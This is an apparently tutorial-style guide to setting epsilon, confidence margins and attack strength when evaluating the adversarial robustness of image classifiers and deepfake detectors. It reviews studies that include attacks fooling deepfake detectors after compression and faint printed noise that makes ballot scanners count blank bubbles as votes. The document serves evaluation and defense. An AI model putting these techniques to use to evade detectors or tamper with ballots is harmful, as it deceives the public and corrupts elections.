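| Images shown to each person | 50: ten bird photographs in five versions each | 50 |
| Share of images altered | 80% | 50% |
| Altered images flagged at 8/255 | Over 80% | 27.4% |
| Altered images flagged at 16/255 | Not tested | 42% |
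| Clean images wrongly flagged | Plotted without a figure | 6.9% in the 8/255 test, 2% in the 16/255 test |

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online. Before the test, each person saw a clean image next to one altered at 8/255, and another clean image next to one altered at 1/255, so they knew what the noise looked like. The test showed each bird clean and altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Someone who remembered the clean version could compare the others with it, which a viewer outside the study could rarely do. Because four out of five images were altered, people who noticed this would have had good reason to answer "altered" when unsure.

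The attacks also differed. At 8/255, the perturbations that Zhao and colleagues tested changed values by about 6 levels on average, below the limit of 8. Image size may add to the gap, because enlarging a small image on a screen turns each altered pixel into a bigger block. The bird photographs were 224 by 224 pixels.

False alarms could matter more than any of these differences. A person who calls every image altered would catch 100% of the attacks without seeing anything. Psychologists therefore combine the share of altered images flagged (the hit rate) with the share of clean images flagged (the false-alarm rate):

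d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell altered images from clean ones.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, d′ is about 0.88 at 8/255 and 1.85 at 16/255. The share of altered images flagged rose by only half, from 27.4% to 42%, but people's ability to tell altered images from clean ones roughly doubled because they also raised fewer false alarms. If Redgrave and Czajka's observers flagged 80% of the altered images at 8/255 and 48% of the clean ones, their d′ would also be 0.88. If they flagged only 10% of the clean ones, their d′ would be 2.12, and they would have been much better at telling the images apart than Zhao and colleagues' observers. We can't tell from the two studies' detection rates alone which case is closer to the truth.

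Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as fully successful, and that small budgets matter most where human operators could catch larger changes. How useful human review is depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one image in 1,000 carries an attack at 8/255 and reviewers perform as they did for Zhao and colleagues. Per 1,000 images, they would flag about 69 clean images and an average of 0.27 attacked ones, so roughly one flag in 250 would be correct. Reviewers would probably become more cautious about flagging images, raising fewer false alarms but missing more attacks.

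Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks at 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that seemed most altered. The researchers told them that half the images were altered, although all 40 were.

| Attack | Average change, in levels | Share of images picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 13.8 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack | 7.9 | 30% |
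| M-Attack-V2 | 9.9 | 32% |

These shares only rank the attacks by how visible they were; they are not detection rates. Everyone had to pick exactly half the images, so the four figures would average 50% even if every perturbation were glaring or none were visible. The ranking shows that people clearly found some attacks easier to see than others at the same epsilon. The average size of the change explains only part of this difference. SSA-CWA made larger changes than AnyAttack, but people picked its images less often, so the pattern of the noise must matter too.

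Neither study used video, so their rates don't measure how visible a perturbation of 16/255 is in a deepfake video. An attack that changes from frame to frame can flicker, which makes it easier to see, while compression and movement can hide it.

### Ballots on screen and on paper

Two studies of voting machines show how much the visibility of noise depends on the medium. Most American voters fill in bubbles on paper ballots, which a scanner reads. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell marked bubbles from blank ones, then attacked those classifiers. They imagined an attacker who compromises a printing company and adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that the machine counts them as votes.

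In the 2025 study, the researchers inspected the altered bubbles themselves. On screen, they noticed the noise at 16/255 but not at 8/255. In print, they judged even 16/255 imperceptible. In the 2026 study, Kamal and colleagues showed printed examples to six US election security experts, and a majority vote also settled on 16/255. The 2026 budget therefore agrees with the 2025 verdict on printed ballots, though not with the one on screen images.

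On screen, VGG-16, one of the networks that Mahmood and colleagues tested, classified every blank bubble correctly at 8/255 and none at 16/255. How robust it appears therefore depends on whether the evaluator thinks people would notice 16 levels of noise. After printing and scanning, the same network withstood even 32/255 on every bubble, because the process destroyed much of the perturbation.

Kamal and colleagues used the experts' 16/255 for both their digital and printed tests. At that budget, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 got every digital example wrong and every printed example right. The digital result is useful as a worst case for the model, but it doesn't describe an attack that the experts judged invisible, because they chose the limit for printed images.

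When an attack could alter only 20 of a bubble's 2,000 pixels, the same expert panel accepted changes of up to 64/255, four times its limit for an attack on every pixel. An L-infinity budget based on visibility is therefore valid only for attacks that spread their changes in a similar way.

An expert panel is a better basis for choosing epsilon than the researchers' own impression, but it isn't a test with voters. Experts who know they are looking for tampering may notice more than a voter who is thinking about candidates. On the other hand, two panelists may see the noise even when a majority of six do not, and an attack on thousands of ballots would probably reach some equally observant voters.

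An attacker may also not need the largest perturbation budget that keeps the change invisible. Mahmood and colleagues considered a two-candidate race with a margin of 2 percentage points, in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. They assumed that every ballot carries the altered bubble, that the machine misreads one in ten of these bubbles, and that 30% of voters whose ballots then seem to contain two votes submit them anyway. The trailing candidate rises from 39.5% to 40.7%, and the leader falls from 41.5% to about 40.2%. An attack with a 10% success rate would therefore change the winner, so the attacker could trade success for a fainter perturbation. A budget that produces 100% success may be unrealistically high for this use.

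### When the true label changes

A robustness test makes sense only while the original label remains correct, however visible the change is. With an epsilon of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image the same plain grey, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the midpoint. No classifier can then do better under attack than one that gives every image the same label.

Images with less contrast reach this point at a much smaller epsilon. Suppose a doctor recognises a disease from a spot that is 16 levels brighter than the rest of the scan around it. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can erase the spot by darkening it by 8 levels and brightening its surroundings by 8. More generally, if two images with different labels differ by no more than 2ε at any pixel, the image halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier can give this image only one label, so it can't be robust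 on both originals. An evaluator can look for such pairs in the test set. If there is one, epsilon is too large for those images.

The absence of such pairs doesn't prove that epsilon is small enough. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered MNIST digits until people saw a different digit. The changes stayed within limits for which some models were provably robust, including 0.3, the standard budget, and the models still gave the original label. A robustness test would count that label as correct, although people would call it wrong. Once epsilon is large enough to allow such changes, a higher robust accuracy can mean that a model keeps the same label when the correct one has changed.

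Whether noise can change an image's true label depends on what the label describes. A ballot bubble's label depends on its appearance, so dark enough noise in a blank bubble amounts to a mark. A deepfake remains fake however much noise is added, because its label depends on its origin. The true label therefore sets no upper limit on epsilon for Hussain and colleagues, but the attacker's purpose does, because a video too noisy to show who is speaking no longer deceives anyone.

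The correct label is harder to decide when the attacked footage is genuine. If someone adds noise to a real recording so that a detector calls it fake, the file has been altered but the events in it still happened. Evaluators who use this attack need to specify that "real" refers to the content. Otherwise, a detector that calls the file fake because it was altered could be counted as correct.

### Attackers who have no need to hide

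In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues challenged the emphasis on invisible changes. They found few realistic situations in which an attacker must start from a particular input and change it so slightly that nobody could tell. Someone who wants a car to fail to detect a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. A spammer needs a message people will read, but it doesn't have to resemble any earlier one.

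The argument applies well to deepfakes, because viewers never see the unattacked version of a fake. The attacker only needs a video that looks normal for the place where it appears, and people are used to blurry, heavily compressed clips. An epsilon based on whether observers can tell an altered image from its original may be much stricter than any limit this attacker faces. An attacker can also crop the video, resize it or add a caption, and each of these can change some pixel values by far more than 16/255.

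The main defense of small budgets is that they keep the test well defined. If any change is allowed as long as a person would still accept the image, the evaluator has to ask people about every altered image, and different evaluators will draw the line in different places. With a small epsilon, a computer can check the limit and two laboratories can run the same test.

The two positions are compatible if the evaluator is clear about what a result proves. Every change within 4/255 is also within 16/255, so a model that fails at the smaller budget also fails at the larger one and against any attacker free to make such changes. Withstanding attacks at a small budget is much weaker evidence of robustness, because real attackers may ignore the limit. Eddoubi and colleagues likewise say that a detector that fails their benchmark is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other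 attacks.

Gilmer and colleagues are right about what a small-budget test leaves out, and a platform shouldn't conclude from a good score on one that its detector is secure. But the test is still an easy way to find weak models.

### Fixing the value before the test

The evaluator should begin with the purpose of the test, since each purpose supports a different basis for epsilon.

| Purpose | Basis for epsilon |
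|---|---|
| Compare a defence with published results | The value used in those results |
| Find out whether the model is fragile at all | The smallest change that the file or medium can hold |
| Assess a system whose inputs people inspect | A visibility test with the same kind of images, attack and display |
| Assess a system whose inputs nobody inspects | The largest change that leaves the input useful to the attacker |

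In a formal assessment, a standard or contract may specify epsilon. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It covers adversarial examples but sets no numerical limit. Before choosing their own value, evaluators should check the standards that apply to the product, including those written to support Article 15 and the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks.

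The evaluator should fix epsilon before seeing any results, whatever the basis for the choice, because it can determine which model ranks higher. Redgrave and Czajka compared standard adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, with their own version, which leaves the most informative parts of each training image unaltered. They used attacks at 8/255 to train bird classifiers with both methods. The table shows robust accuracy for one architecture, with a computer choosing which parts to leave unaltered.

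| Epsilon in the test | Standard training | Their version |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 27.79% | 43.97% |
| 2/255 | 22.19% | 31.68% |
| 4/255 | 13.37% | 13.67% |
| 8/255 | 4.59% | 1.64% |

An evaluator could promote the new method by reporting only 1/255, where it leads by 16 points, or dismiss it by reporting only 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka avoided this problem by publishing all four results. Even an evaluator who plans to report many budgets should name the main one in advance, because readers will remember a single number.

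Before running the full test, the evaluator should also ask people who don't know the original labels to classify a sample of images altered by the full budget, including some with low contrast. If they often give a label that differs from the original, epsilon is too large, even if other papers use the same value. This check is separate from whether the noise is visible, because a person may see heavy noise on a photograph of a dog and still be sure it shows a dog.

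If the choice of epsilon rests on visibility, the record should include who judged it, how many people took part, what they knew beforehand, how they viewed the images and what share of clean images they flagged. Here is an invented example of an adequate record for a deepfake test: "Epsilon is 8/255, fixed before the first attack. Twenty people from outside the project each watched 40 compressed clips at normal speed on a laptop. Half the clips were altered, and no one saw two versions of the same clip. They flagged 30% of the altered clips and 20% of the clean ones." A reader can calculate a d′ of about 0.32 from these figures and decide whether that is close enough to invisible for their purpose.

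## Setting the confidence margin and the stopping rule

Epsilon limits how far an attack may change an input, but many attacks stop well before the limit. The stopping rule affects both the success rate and the distortion. An attack that stops at the first wrong label keeps its distortion low, but compressing the file may restore the correct label.

### The Carlini–Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that makes a classifier give a chosen label, t. A label jumps from one class to another, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the condition "the label is t" with a penalty, f, and searched for the change δ that minimises

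D(x, x + δ) + c × f(x + δ)

while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. D is the distance between the original and the altered image, and the constant c sets how heavily the penalty counts against that distance. The penalty is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The inner maximum is the highest logit of any class other than t. Subtracting the logit of t from it gives the gap the attack still has to close. Once t has the highest logit, this difference is negative, and the outer maximum keeps it from falling below −κ.

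When the target is Real, the frame with a logit of 2.0 for Fake and 0.5 for Real starts with a penalty of 1.5. The penalty reaches 0 at the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, it stays at 0 past the boundary, so any further change to the frame only adds distance. With κ = 3, it keeps falling until Real's logit exceeds Fake's by 3, which gives Real a probability of 95%.

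On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that makes f zero or less. With a positive κ, that test doesn't guarantee the full margin, because f is already below zero when t leads by less than κ. An evaluator who wants the full margin has to accept only examples for which f equals −κ.

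In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) calls the full attack too complicated and prefers plain gradient descent. The margin doesn't depend on that choice, since f can also serve as the loss in a simpler attack.

### Stopping at the boundary

Hussain and colleagues used f with two classes and κ = 0 as their white-box loss, which is the Fake logit minus the Real logit, or zero if that difference is negative. They dropped the distance term and capped the change at 16/255 instead. When a frame crosses the boundary, the loss and its gradient become zero and the attack stops.

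Setting κ to 0 doesn't guarantee a lead, but a frame can still land some way past the boundary because each step moves pixel values by a whole level. In the linear model with 120,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, one step of 1/255 shifts the gap by 4.7. The frame above would go from 1.5 on the Fake side to 3.2 on the Real side, which is a 96% probability of Real. Hussain and colleagues show sample frames that the detectors label Real "with a probability of 1".

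### What compression does to the successes

A confidence margin matters when something changes the file after the attack. The mildest change is rounding pixel values to integers, and Carlini and Wagner count successes only after this rounding. Compression changes the image much more. It removes some of the fine detail that makes up the perturbation, and it can push a frame barely over the boundary back to the Fake side.

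When Hussain and colleagues saved their attacked videos as MJPEG, which stores each frame as a JPEG image, the success rate of the basic white-box attack fell from 99.85% to 58.46% on XceptionNet and from 98.15% to 92.72% on MesoNet. The XceptionNet result depended heavily on how the fakes were made. It still classified 95.10% of the NeuralTextures frames as Real, but only 43.11% of the DeepFakes frames.

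The version built to survive compression averages the loss over 12 random variants of the frame at each step: three blurred, three with added noise, three shifted, and three shrunk and enlarged again. The attack stops only when it succeeds on the sampled variants, so it builds up a margin against image changes instead of a margin in logits. It later passed the JPEG test even though none of the variants is a JPEG.

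After MJPEG compression, this attack still fooled XceptionNet on 98.23% of frames. Most of its lead over the basic attack comes from making larger changes, and only about 10 points remain when both have a mean distortion of 0.008. Those 10 points are an average over four kinds of fake. Both attacks exceeded 98% on NeuralTextures, but this attack added 16.5 points on FaceSwap.

Hussain and colleagues don't explain how they brought the basic attack up to 0.008. The printed loss is zero past the boundary, so the attack could not have continued on it alone. They must have changed the step size, the loss or the stopping rule, and each change could give a different result.

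The 58.46% is also a poor estimate of what an attacker with a budget of 16/255 could achieve after compression. The basic attack typically used one level of the 16 it was allowed. Its rate was low largely because it stopped early.

Larger distortion alone doesn't guarantee that an attack survives compression, though. The basic black-box attack on XceptionNet had a mean distortion of 0.045, and 63.69% of its frames passed as Real after compression. The black-box attack built to survive compression reached 83.94% with almost the same distortion, 0.047. Some of that 20-point gain may come from better gradient estimates, since the second attack used four times as many samples per estimate.

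The team also tested H.264, a common codec for online video that compresses across frames as well as within them, but only with the white-box attack built to survive compression. At a quantisation setting of 40, which FaceForensics++ uses for its low-quality videos, the attack fooled XceptionNet on 80.39% of frames and MesoNet on 90.50%. The team reported no rates for the basic attack or for unattacked fakes at this setting. Compression this heavy probably makes the detectors miss some fakes even without an attack, so we don't know how much the attack contributed.

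Tests on detectors of AI-generated images show why one compression level is not enough. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that light JPEG compression, at quality 90, slightly improved detection of attacked images, but heavier compression outweighed the gain. In *TIGA* (2026), after compression at quality 30, 29.43% of images from PGD, an iterative gradient attack, passed as real, compared with 2.43% from SimBA, a query-based attack. These attacks were least successful at qualities from 30 to 75. This is probably because compression erodes both the perturbation and the traces that detectors use to identify fakes, and which loss matters more depends on the quality setting.

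Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, argue for testing detectors on images that have been resized, compressed and re-encoded as they would be on real platforms. The same applies to any attack figure meant to describe a system in use. The evaluator should run the detector on the file the system would receive, at several quality settings if the platform's own is unknown.

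### Why kappa is a judgement

Neekhara and colleagues continued their per-frame attacks until the target label scored above 0.99. In a model with two classes, a probability p corresponds to a logit gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0.99 means a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.999 would have meant gaps of about 2.2 and 6.9. They give no reason for choosing 0.99. The loss they print is zero past the decision boundary, so it can't by itself drive the score to 0.99, and they don't say what did.

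With more than two classes, the target's probability doesn't determine its logit lead over the runner-up. If a model has 1,000 classes and gives the target 99%, the lead is 4.6 when one class holds the remaining 1%, and 11.5 when the other 999 share it equally.

The scale of the logits causes a worse problem. Multiplying all of a detector's logits by ten doesn't change the order of the classes, so every image keeps its label.

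| | Original detector | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake and Real logits before the attack | 2.0 and 0.5 | 20 and 5 |
| Fake and Real logits after the attack | 1.0 and 1.5 | 10 and 15 |
| Label after the attack | Real | Real |
| Lead of Real | 0.5 | 5 |
| Probability of Real | 62% | 99.3% |

The attacked image is identical in both columns, but rescaling makes the same κ ten times easier to reach. With κ = 5, or with a threshold of 0.99, the attack on the rescaled detector is finished, while the attack on the original has to continue.

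This happened with defensive distillation, a proposed defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, the temperature, and then removes the division when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100. Yet the distance to the nearest adversarial examples they could find had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). A κ of 5 would therefore be a substantial margin relative to the ordinary network's logits, but a negligible one relative to the distilled network's.

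The large logits also misled earlier evaluators, because they pushed the softmax output so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient vanished and attacks relying on it failed. This is a good reason to define the loss on logits, as Carlini and Wagner do, even though the confidence margin then depends on the logits' scale.

Developers may also change the scale for reasons unrelated to security. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) treats temperature as an ordinary training setting and reports that values from 30 to 70 can improve a model. Two detectors with equal accuracy can therefore have logits on very different scales, so an evaluator who applies the same κ to both is not testing them equally.

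Within one model, the margin is more informative. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) found a correlation of 0.68 between an input's logit margin and its robustness to attack, which leaves more than half of the variation in robustness unexplained.

An evaluator can remove the effect of logit scale by stating κ as a fraction of the model's typical lead, such as the median lead on unattacked inputs that it classifies correctly. If that median is 8, a κ of 4 is one half. Multiplying the logits by ten changes these to 80 and 40, but the fraction stays the same. Whether half is enough is still a matter of judgement. If an operator uses a decision threshold other than 50%, the lead has to be measured from that threshold.

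Defining survival involves the same kind of choice. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) counts an adversarial example as surviving JPEG compression if it loses less than 0.05 in confidence. An image whose confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.90 would not count, although the classifier would still misclassify it.

### What a larger margin costs

Carlini and Wagner don't report distortion for different values of κ, but one of their measurements allows a rough estimate. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. If the gap between the target's logit and the largest other logit also changes linearly, including past the boundary, then an attack that starts with a gap of g and continues to a margin of κ needs (g + κ) / g times the distortion of one that stops at the boundary.

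A κ of 4.6 multiplies the distortion by 4.1 if the initial gap is 1.5, but by only 1.5 if the gap is 10. The relative increase is largest for frames the detector classified with low confidence. A fixed κ can therefore raise the mean distortion several-fold on a weak detector while barely changing it on a confident one.

More distortion can make an attack easier to see. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, attacked 80 photographs until a network gave the wrong label a certainty of 0.99. They showed 35 people each original beside its altered version for five seconds. On average, people called the two identical less than half the time, but they did so more than half the time when a different attack reached the same certainty by concentrating its changes in detailed parts of the image. Göpfert and colleagues list target certainty among the things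 that affect visibility, but they tested only 0.99, so we can't tell from the study how much a lower margin would have helped.

### Transfer to other models

A larger margin often helps an attack built on a substitute model carry over to the target. One explanation, from *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), is that two models' decision boundaries tend to lie closer to each other than to the data. If an image is 4 levels from the substitute's boundary and 5 from the target's, an attack that stops at the substitute's boundary fails on the target, but one more level would be enough.

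Carlini and Wagner tested this by training two MNIST models, each on half the training data, and raising κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that transferred rose linearly until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the target was a distilled network, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. These values come from the logits of one small source network, so they don't show what κ a deepfake detector would need. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recommend high-confidence examples for transfer tests.

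An attack can also run without stopping early. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses attacks that maximize confidence within the permitted change, and notes that they tend to transfer better than minimum-distance attacks but alter the input more.

Newer work only partly supports a large margin. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) derives a guaranteed minimum for targeted transfer of 1 − 2b / g², or zero if that is negative, where g is the target's margin in an idealised model and b limits how far real models depart from that ideal on average. The paper writes b as a kappa with a bar, but it is unrelated to the confidence margin. With b = 0.02, a margin of 0.4 guarantees 75% transfer and a margin of 0.8 guarantees 94%. However, g is the margin in the ideal model, and an attacker can only raise the margin on the source model.

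Optimizing an attack further on the source model can even be counterproductive. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) built attacks on a neural network that detects malware and tried them on a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. It divided the success rate on the target by the rate on the source. This ratio was 19.4% higher on average for a one-step attack than for an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack exploited peculiarities of the source. But a higher ratio doesn't always mean a higher success rate on the target. An attack with rates of 50% on the source and 40% on the target has a ratio of 0.8, while an attack with rates of 90% and 60% has a ratio of 0.67 but fools the target more often.

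Neekhara and colleagues tested attacks on each of four detectors against the other three. Their results show that a confidence threshold is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer. Their transfer attack, unlike their basic one, averaged the loss over random shifts, noise and resizing. The transfer rates below are means over the three other detectors.

| Source detector | Basic attack: distortion | Basic attack: transfer | Transfer attack: distortion | Transfer attack: transfer |
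|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7, NTech Lab | 0.013 | 70.0% | 0.018 | 82.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7, Selim | 0.007 | 51.7% | 0.010 | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet-B3, Team WM | 0.005 | 19.5% | 0.008 | 43.0% |
| XceptionNet, Team WM | 0.006 | 12.5% | 0.018 | 42.8% |

With the same threshold, average transfer for the basic attack ranged from 12.5% to 70.0%. Distortion explains some of this variation, since the attack that transferred best also made the largest changes. But the transfer attacks on the NTech Lab detector and on XceptionNet both had a distortion of 0.018, yet one transferred almost twice as well as the other.

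Transfer also depends on how similar the models are. Basic attacks built against the NTech Lab detector fooled Selim's detector, which has the same architecture, on 94.0% of videos and EfficientNet-B3 on 49.5%. Attacks built against Selim's detector fooled NTech Lab's on only 59.5%, so a single figure for a pair of models would be misleading.

Over all 12 pairs, the transfer attack raised the mean success rate from 38.4% to 60.7% and the mean distortion from 0.0077 to 0.0135. There is no comparison at equal distortion, so we can't separate the effect of the method from that of the larger distortion, as we can for compression. Neekhara and colleagues also didn't try any threshold other than 0.99. Their tables are therefore evidence that attacks transfer between detectors, but not that the 0.99 threshold causes the transfer.

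### Choosing and sweeping the margin

An evaluator should decide what the attack is meant to measure before choosing κ.

| Purpose | Margin | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the decision boundary | κ = 0 | Median distortion |
| Survival of processing | Several values of κ | Success on the delivered file |
| Transfer | Several values of κ | Success on models that played no part in building the attack |

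To measure survival and transfer, the evaluator runs the attack at several values of κ, from zero up to the point where success stops rising. In an invented sweep against a deepfake detector, with epsilon set to 16/255, the attack fools the detector on 99% of uncompressed frames at every κ.

| κ | Frames that reach the margin | Success after compression | Median distortion, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
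| 0 | 99% | 58% | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 71% | 2 |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 4 |
| 10 | 70% | 90% | 9 |
| 20 | 15% | 91% | 16 |

At κ = 20, most frames use the whole budget without reaching the margin. They still count as successes if the detector labels them Real. Counting only the frames that reached the margin would give a success rate of 15% and make the detector look far more robust than it is.

Which row to report depends on the question. If it is how often an attacker limited to 16/255 can get a compressed frame past the detector, the best estimate is 91%. Epsilon already limits the change, so stopping earlier only weakens the attack. If the question is how much change an attacker needs, the rows from 0 to 10 are more useful, because they show that gaining the last few percentage points of success more than doubles the distortion. The 91% success rate and the distortion of 1 level come from different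 rows, so together they don't describe a single attack.

For a transfer test, the evaluator should choose the confidence margin κ on one set of videos and target models and report results on another, because a real attacker can't try every margin on the hidden target and keep the best.

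## Sweeping epsilon and checking that the attack is strong enough

Testing at one epsilon gives a single point on the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy, as estimated by attacks, against epsilon from zero upwards. The full curve shows whether a comparison between two models depends on the choice of epsilon, and its shape can reveal that an attack isn't working.

### Building the curve

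For each image, let d be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. If the classifier is already wrong without an attack, d is 0. Scionis and colleagues define the curve as the share of images for which d is larger than epsilon:

robust accuracy at ε = (images with d > ε) / (all images)

Suppose a minimum-norm attack on ten images finds distances of 0, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9 and 10 levels out of 255. The evaluator counts how many distances lie above each epsilon. Nine are above 0, so clean accuracy is 90%. Eight are above 4, so robust accuracy at 4/255 is 80%. Only two are above 8, so it falls to 20% at 8/255, and none are above 10, so it is zero at 10/255. One run of the attack therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against epsilon. If the attack had failed on an image, that image would count as robust at every epsilon, just as its distance would count as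 infinite in a median.

A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each epsilon. Perfect runs at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would give accuracies of 80%, 20% and 0% on the same images. The true accuracy at 6/255 is 40%, but a straight line between the first two points gives 50%. Carlini and colleagues recommend a binary search on each image instead. The evaluator tries a budget in the middle of the range, then moves to the lower half if the attack succeeds and the upper half if it fails. If the attack works at 32/255, five more runs find the smallest budget, in whole numbers of 255ths, at which it succeeds.

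Sorting the distortions from a single fixed-budget run doesn't give a valid curve of accuracy against epsilon. An attack that always uses its full budget of 16/255 has a distortion of 16 levels on every image where it succeeds, so the curve would stay at 90% up to 15/255 and then drop to zero. This would make the model look far more robust than it is.

### When two curves cross

The table below adds a second model, B, tested on the same ten images. The numbers are the distances in levels.

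| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |

Counting gives these two curves:

| Epsilon | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 90% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 50% |
| 6/255 | 40% | 40% |
| 8/255 | 20% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 10% |

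Model A leads by 30 points at 4/255, but model B leads by 20 points at 8/255. Both budgets are common, so a paper could honestly report either model as more robust.

Scionis and colleagues looked for such reversals among 30 published models trained to resist attacks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They ranked the models at ten values of epsilon. Under the L-infinity norm, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five. Some of these moves probably mean little, because a handful of images can change the order of models with nearly equal accuracy. But one pair of ImageNet models clearly reverses. At an epsilon of 4/255, the standard for that dataset, model I3 has a robust accuracy of 54.1% and model I1 has 45.3%, but I1 overtakes I3 at larger values.

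### Ranking models without a reference epsilon

To avoid relying on one budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index. They construct a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image, and call its curve the defense frontier. A real model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. A score of 1 means no other model in the pool did better on any image.

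Each image counts towards robust accuracy until epsilon reaches that image's distance, so the area under a complete curve equals the mean distance. This is 5.9 levels for A and 7.4 for B. Taking the larger distance for each image gives a frontier mean of 8.8, so the indices are 0.67 and 0.84. Because the formula divides every model's area by the same number, adding a model to the pool can change all the scores but not the order of the models already in it.

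On ImageNet, the index moves I3 from first place to fourth.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Index |
|---|---|---|
| I3 | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| I9 | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| I10 | 53.1% | 82.0% |
| I4 | 51.3% | 79.5% |

Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images for each model, so I3's lead over I9 at 4/255 is one image, but the two differ by almost 9 points on the index.

The index still depends on a judgement about which budgets matter, because an area gives equal weight to every unit of epsilon. Model B scores higher because of four images that need changes of 12 to 20 levels, which contribute 62 of its total of 74. If people would notice any change above 8/255, robustness beyond that point has little value. With both curves cut off at 8/255, the areas fall to 5.6 for A and 4.4 for B, so A scores higher. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show whether a model is robust to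 small changes or to large ones, and advise choosing according to the use.

Choosing the weights explicitly is more transparent, because readers who disagree with them can recalculate with their own. For example, an evaluator who considers 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 equally important can average the three results, which gives 63% for A and 50% for B.

Sweeping epsilon still requires choosing a norm, and the choice can change how models rank. One CIFAR-10 model, C8, was trained against L1 attacks. It ranks first of 20 by the index under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, but 16th under L-infinity.

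### Why a failed attack proves little

These curves come from attacks, so they give only upper bounds on robustness. The errors that an attack misses can account for most of a model's apparent robustness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained vision networks with an iterative gradient attack, first with 10 steps and then with 200. They counted only images that each network had classified correctly. ViT-B/16 withstood the 10-step attack on 60.1% of images but the 200-step attack on only 8.4%, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2 percentage points. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points.

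A network's survival rate after 10 steps did not predict how much it would later lose under the long attack (rank correlation −0.006). Running the long attack on every network took 41 GPU-hours, compared with about 2 for the short one, so Huang and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the short test. They measured how much more ten steps reduced the correct class's lead than one step did, and divided this difference by the reduction that the gradient at the original image predicted. The resulting measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 networks, choosing them by this measure would include 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while ranking by survival found only 5.

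### Four checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues list simple tests that a working attack should pass. Four of them apply to almost any evaluation.

| Check | Why it should hold | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Success never falls as epsilon grows | Every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255 | The search is flawed |
| Success reaches 100% at a large enough epsilon | With an epsilon of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other | The evaluator is applying the attack incorrectly |
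| Doubling the number of steps doesn't raise success | A search that has converged has little left to find | The attack stopped too early |
| White-box attacks succeed more often than black-box ones | A white-box attacker can also do anything a black-box attacker can | The gradients are misleading the attack |

For the second check, the evaluator has to extend the curve far beyond any budget of practical interest. The number of steps needed for the third check varies widely. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. The evaluator should keep adding steps until the success rate levels off.

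Failing the fourth check is often a sign of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction, so an attack that follows it fails. A black-box attack that doesn't rely on the model's gradient may still find these examples. Carlini and colleagues suggest examining the inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeded and looking for what they have in common.

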